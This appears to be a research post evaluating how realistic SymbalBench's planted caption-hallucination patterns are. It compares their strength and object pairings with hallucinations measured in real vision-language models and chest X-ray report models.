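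When only 215 of 5,000 images show a bus, a ratio of 3.1 can't produce a V of 0.3, because V would be 0.29 even if every bus caption mentioned a false handbag.

By this estimate, only about 12% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's false handbags appear with a bus, so correcting all of its bus captions would leave most of the false handbags in place. In the earlier example of a planted pattern with V = 0.3, the corresponding share was 37%.

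The patterns with higher ratios could be as strong as some of the planted ones. If a false statement occurs almost only with *v*, and *v* is uncommon, V is roughly the square root of the error rate among images that show *v*. If 9% of the monitor captions falsely mentioned a printer, V would be about 0.3. For V to reach 0.9, SymbalBench's highest level, more than 80% of them would have to do so, which seems very unlikely for any usable captioner.

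Hosseini and colleagues' results allow a broader comparison. For each COCO object, they had GPT-4 suggest cues, meaning things that often appear with it, such as a street for a fire hydrant. They then asked each model whether the object was present in images that didn't contain it, using the 100 images that showed the cue most clearly and the 100 that showed it least. The table shows how often each model wrongly answered yes, using the cue with the largest effect for each object and averaging over objects. The last column assumes that 10% of images show the cue.

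| Model | With the cue | Without it | Ratio | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 21.8% | 2.7% | 8.1 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.2 | 18.1% | 3.8% | 4.8 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2-VL | 13.5% | 1.8% | 7.5 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2% | 1.4% | 8.0 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.5 | 6.8% | 0.3% | 22.7 | 0.20 |

These values are probably too high for typical patterns, because Hosseini and colleagues picked the strongest cue for each object and used the most extreme images. They also asked direct questions, which may produce different errors from open-ended captioning. Even so, every V in the table is below 0.3, although V may exceed 0.3 for individual objects.

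Qwen3.5, the newest of the five models, makes the fewest errors but has by far the highest ratio. If better captioners follow the same trend, their errors will be rarer but more closely tied to particular scenes, and V alone would not show the change.

Symbal found the handbag pattern even though V was only about 0.1, so it can sometimes detect patterns much weaker than the planted ones. How often it does so is unknown, but Varma and colleagues could measure this by adding datasets with V = 0.1. With 4,349 photographs, a pattern of that strength would give a chi-squared statistic of about 43, well above the threshold of roughly 20 needed when testing every pair of COCO categories.

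### Objects that appear together

Real patterns often involve objects that appear together in training data. Li and colleagues, who built POPE, found this for dining tables, chairs and cars. In photographs with a chair, 52% to 59% of the objects that four models hallucinated were among the ten that most often appear with chairs. For cars, the range was 60% to 76%. If hallucinations were spread evenly across the other 79 COCO categories, ten objects would account for 13%. Some of the excess must arise because objects that often appear with chairs are also common in photographs generally.

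*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) scored captions by adding up how often their objects are mentioned together across many descriptions. Captions with hallucinations tended to score higher. This is weaker evidence, because the sum can also grow with the number of objects, and longer captions have more chances for mistakes.

A better way to separate real hallucinations from missing labels is to remove the object. Hosseini and colleagues deleted the parts of COCO images that contained an object and asked three models whether the object was there. The models answered yes 35% to 40% of the time when the image had a strong cue for the object and 15% to 16% when it didn't. The gap left by the deletion may suggest what was there, but this applies to both groups of images.

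The cue can also be in the caption. *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* (2025) proposes that objects a model has already mentioned can lead it to add others that usually go with them. A captioner that writes "bus" might add a handbag because of that word, whatever the photograph shows. Varma and colleagues' audits can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the bus in the photograph, since a caption for a photograph of a bus will usually mention the bus. Comparing captions that mention the bus with captions that overlook it would help.

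These associations affect more than objects. *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes models that assume a chef is cooking or that someone near a bike is riding it. SymbalBench's photograph datasets contain neither these errors nor false details such as the white tablecloth or the black phone, because each planted sentence only says that an object is present.

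Planted errors also differ from real ones in where they occur when *v* is absent. In real captions, false handbags probably cluster in other street scenes and places with people. SymbalBench's designers chose captions by whether the image showed *v*, so when there is no bus, a false handbag could appear as easily in the caption of a giraffe photo as in that of a street scene. This makes the bus easier to identify, because few other street features are as closely linked to the error. In real captions, Symbal often can't isolate one feature. For the false televisions, it returned a desk, a computer monitor and a keyboard.

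### Diseases and devices

Varma and colleagues didn't audit any model that writes X-ray reports, so the evidence for their 25 medical pairs comes from other studies. The best-supported pair is pneumothorax (air around a lung) with a chest tube, or chest drain. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists chest drains among the known shortcuts for models that classify X-rays. A model can learn to recognise the drain instead of the condition, and appear accurate until it is tested on patients without a drain.

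*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes the same mistake in a model that explains its conclusions in words. The model wrongly reported a pneumothorax and, when asked for its evidence, cited the chest drain. This matches the planted pair exactly, but it is a single case, and a model's stated reason may not be what caused its answer.

Other medical pairs have a weaker basis. Surgical clips and the wires left after heart surgery are signs of past operations, so they could plausibly be linked to an enlarged heart. A link between surgical clips and a pneumothorax is less obvious, but SymbalBench plants that pair too.

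Many false findings may not depend on a device. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that five of them invented diseases on normal chest X-rays while reporting near-perfect confidence. Such errors in patients without devices would weaken the association in real reports. *HalluCXR* also counts diseases that a model fails to mention. SymbalBench plants only false statements, so it can't test whether an evaluator detects repeated omissions.

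### Which planted pairs are realistic

The most realistic photograph pairs are the two that Varma et al. also found in real captions. Several others pair a false object with one that often appears in the same scene, such as a false mouse with a keyboard, sink with a toilet, or microwave with a refrigerator. These pairs resemble the errors that Li et al. and Hosseini et al. measured.

Pairs based only on how common an object is are harder to judge, because a common object may not suit the scene. A captioner might well add a person to a photograph of a bench but is unlikely to add a car to a photograph of broccoli, and SymbalBench includes both pairs.

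The random pairs are mostly unrealistic. They include a false surfboard with an airplane, a false zebra with a keyboard and a false orange with a sheep. A keyboard doesn't look like a zebra, and the two rarely appear together. Natural patterns can be surprising too. In *DASH*, beads made a model report a leopard, though beads can look like a leopard's spots.

Random pairs are useful for testing whether a dataset-level evaluator relies on the data. An evaluator could answer "mouse" just because the images contain keyboards, without finding any errors, but it would not answer "zebra" that way. But a false zebra is probably much easier to reject than a false mouse, so these pairs may overstate how well an evaluator would identify *t* in real captions.

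Missing labels are the bigger risk with realistic pairs. Hosseini and colleagues excluded dining tables, keyboards and sports balls from their hallucination results on COCO because so many of these objects were unlabeled. SymbalBench plants false mentions of dining tables in about ten pairs, including those with a pizza, a cake and a sandwich. Many of those photographs probably show a table, which would make the planted sentences true.
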